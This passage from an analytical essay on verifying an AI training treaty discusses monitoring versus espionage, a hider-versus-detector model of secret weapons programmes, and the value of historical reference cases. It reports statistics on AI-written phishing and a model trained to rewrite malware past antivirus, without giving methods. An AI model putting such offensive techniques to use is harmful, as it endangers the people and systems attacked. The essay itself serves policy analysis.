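This prediction fits a ban on military AI better than a ceiling on training. Kimpson and colleagues could distinguish undisguised training from other computing in simulated power readings, so inspectors might not have to read any code. A training ceiling might therefore belong at the top right, where states have signed agreements with restricted inspections. But permitted and forbidden runs would differ only in size, which a power reading doesn't show directly. The data also leave out components such as microprocessors, so they include no case much like AI chips. And Vaynman and Volpe classified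 each technology knowing how the talks had ended, which may have made their theory look more accurate than it is.

### Better analysis also reveals more secrets

Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better sensors and software don't always ease the tension, even if inspectors can learn enough from outside, because states can turn the same information to other uses. Daley applies the argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the War on the Rocks article that recounts the dispute over three or seven inspections.

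If a laboratory agreed to report only its total chip use each week, a rival could combine those totals with satellite images, electricity data, job advertisements and published research to infer when the laboratory starts new experiments and how often its chips break down. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. So a government deciding whether to allow monitoring has to worry about what future software might find in the data.

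Daley thinks fear of spying and demands for proof can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The treaty's opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid. Better software speeds this up because it lets inspectors detect more, which gives the inspected state more to fear.

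Something similar happened with nuclear tests. A bomb that explodes in a large underground cavity shakes the ground less, which can help hide a test. How practical this was depended on the rock, the construction, and what other signs the digging would leave. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed the conditions that made cheating easiest and called the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be, and the science alone could not settle the matter.

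Daley recommends that both countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, measuring what each method detects and what information it leaks. A Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests and contributed to the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty, but the work took two decades. An AI version would need to work in much shorter rounds. Daley doesn't measure how strongly any step in the loop affects the next, so it is unclear whether the loop would run as he describes.

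### AI for attackers and defenders

AI can help both the state that hides and the inspectors who search. The best measurements of how much it helps each side come from phishing and malware, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so these numbers are a poor guide to what models can do now.

In a study published in late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% clicked the link in emails that AI had researched and written without help. The share was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates for AI and expert emails could differ by 20 points or more, but the gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be chance. The study also tested how well AI models detect phishing, and the best recognised about 97% of the phishing emails without flagging a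 genuine one. Those emails weren't written to fool that model, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect emails that an attacker had first tested against it.

Hoxhunt, which sells training in how to spot phishing, reported in 2025 that its AI system had become 24% more effective than its human experts at tricking customers' staff, after being 31% less effective in 2023. Hoxhunt benefits from alarming figures, but it compared the AI with its own experts both times, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

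In 2025 the security firm Outflank announced that it had trained a freely available model to rewrite malware to get past Microsoft's business antivirus product. About 8% of attempts succeeded, compared with under 1% for general models without that training. At an 8% success rate, someone who rehearsed 30 independent attempts in private would have a 92% chance that at least one passed.

Outflank sells tools for simulated attacks, and I know of no independent test of its figure. In November 2025 Google's security researchers described malware that used an AI model to rewrite its own code as it ran. Google said the malware was still experimental and couldn't yet break into a computer.

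In August 2025, Microsoft tested an AI system for defenders that takes unfamiliar programs apart to judge whether they are malicious. On nearly 4,000 files that other automated tools couldn't classify, it found about 26% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. The low detection rate isn't surprising for files this hard. Microsoft reported that almost nine in ten flagged files were malicious. That share was high only because malicious files were so common in the test. If only 5% of the files had been malicious, the same error rates would have made about three in four flags wrong.

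Defenders did better in an American government contest. The research agency DARPA planted security flaws in widely used software and asked teams to build AI systems that could find and fix them. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the previous year's round, and fixed 68%. But the teams had the software's source code, and an attacker can use the same skill to find flaws and leave them open.

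None of this shows which side gains more in a contest over hidden data centres. AI could help inspectors search satellite images and trade records for places where chips might be. It could also help a state disguise its power readings or do without engineers who might reveal the site. A hidden data centre would still need electricity and cooling, but better training methods could reduce how much. A state that finds such a method may be able to train a forbidden model within the permitted amount of computing.

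Another asymmetry seems peculiar to an AI treaty. A state that cheated successfully would have a better AI system than the treaty allows and could use it to hide its next project, while inspectors who kept to the rules would have to search with permitted models.

### A model of the race

How fast each side improves may matter more than who leads now. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled this for secret nuclear weapons programmes. They gave the hiders' ability at time *t* a score *P* and the world's ability to detect them a score *D*, and called the difference the relative advantage index:

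RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

They started with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, an index of −30, to reflect the common view that detectors are well ahead. The chance of detecting a secret programme is then

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 is a floor, since a programme always has some chance of exposure. When the two sides are level, the formula gives a 55% chance of detection, or 50% without the floor. A small change in the index around zero changes that chance a lot. An earlier version of the equation in the article has a sign reversed, so that detection would rise as hiders pulled ahead.

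| Index | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| −30 (assumed for today) | Over 99.9% |
| −10 | 98% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +10 | 12% |

Allison and Herzog chose the 0.4 in their formula to match the IAEA's 90% detection goal. But the formula gives 90% only when detectors lead by about five points, and the detectors start with a lead of 30, which makes detection practically certain. That near-certainty is hard to reconcile with the record, which includes an Iraqi nuclear programme that inspectors largely missed until 1991.

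*P* rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. *D* rises in jumps of 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have usually improved monitoring only after a crisis. The model estimates the chance that at least one secret programme escapes detection within ten years. The last column assumes larger and earlier detector upgrades, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot".

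| Scenario | Growth rate of *P* per year | What the rate comes from | Hiders draw level after | At least one undetected programme in ten years | With the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | Spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images | 6.3 years | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | Doubling of transistors every two years, and the time between two OpenAI models | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% |
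| Transformative AI | 1.19 | AI abilities that double every seven months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% |

Allison and Herzog borrowed their growth rates by analogy from the spread of printers and the progress of language models, so none of the rates measures how well a state can hide anything.

Another assumption in the model is that AI speeds up hiding but not finding. If *D* followed the same kind of curve from its start of 50, with the same ceiling and growth rate, the hiders would never take the lead. In the fastest scenario, detection would still be above 98% in year 3 and about 65% in year 5, and it would settle near 55% as both sides reached the ceiling. So the result that hiders win when AI moves quickly depends heavily on the assumption that detectors can't use AI as fast. That assumption has some support, since inspectors need permission and money that hiders don't, but nobody has measured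 the lag.

The attempt rate limits the results too. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, or half an attempt per decade. Since they also assume at least a 10% chance of detection, the chance of at least one undetected programme can't exceed 36%, and the 33% in the fastest scenario is close to that maximum. They checked the attempt rate against the two known secret programmes that began after 1991, which leaves out any that stayed secret. When they assume that more states try as hiding gets easier, the figure for the fastest scenario rises to 76%.

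They also claim that raising the floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases. Under their formula, the increase would cut the expected number of undetected programmes by about 6%. Their other results on the floor agree with the formula, so the claim is probably a slip.

Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way of structuring the problem, not as a forecast. Their most useful result for a treaty is probably that, when hiding improves quickly, upgrading a detector two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade. A treaty that needed years of talks before inspectors could add a sensor would lose much of that benefit.

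### Whether the older cases belong in the comparison

One objection to using these older contests as evidence is that nothing closely resembles a great power hiding an AI project. The answer may also depend on which past cases someone picks. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have caught every serious violation known to have occurred under them, while the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 15 years before a defector revealed its scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the nuclear cases imply a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time and the biological ones 10%. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of 50%, and giving the nuclear cases four times the weight gives 74%. The weights come from judgement, so a critic can say the estimate is only an opinion presented as historical evidence.

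Andersson Sundén and colleagues rely on past treaties but identify three ways they are a poor guide to AI. A nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use, but a data centre can be used to develop both medical models and cyberweapons. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while leading AI engineers may earn several hundred thousand dollars or more, so a treaty body would struggle to hire and keep experts. Chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas AI inspectors would have to revise their methods continually.

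Daley raises the deeper objection that some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that neither could win, so they can't show how a state that expected a lasting lead in AI would behave. He therefore uses arms control for its methods and doesn't assume the strategic situation is the same.

IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control", 2026) disputes the claim that AI is too intangible to verify. Many people also doubted that New START could be verified, and the United States and Russia never inspected each other's whole arsenals, but exchanged data and opened part of their forces. On this view, governments lack the political will for an AI treaty, as nuclear negotiators also did for long periods. But verifying New START meant counting missiles and warheads, while the proposal to test only the riskiest AI models relies on each state to say honestly which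 models those are. Panda also defends learning from nuclear verification, and wants experts to prepare the technical work now even if an agreement looks unlikely.

I think the best reason to use reference classes is that people who reject them still have to judge how relevant past cases are. An engineer who predicts that sensors will catch hidden training because the physics favours them is assuming that earlier confident predictions about detectors are a poor guide. Past cases at least show how such predictions turned out. They are safer for estimating one part of the problem at a time, such as how often insiders talk or how much a detector's accuracy falls on unfamiliar methods, than for estimating the overall chance that a treaty would work. Inspectors could then replace each estimate taken from past cases once there was better data from real data centres.
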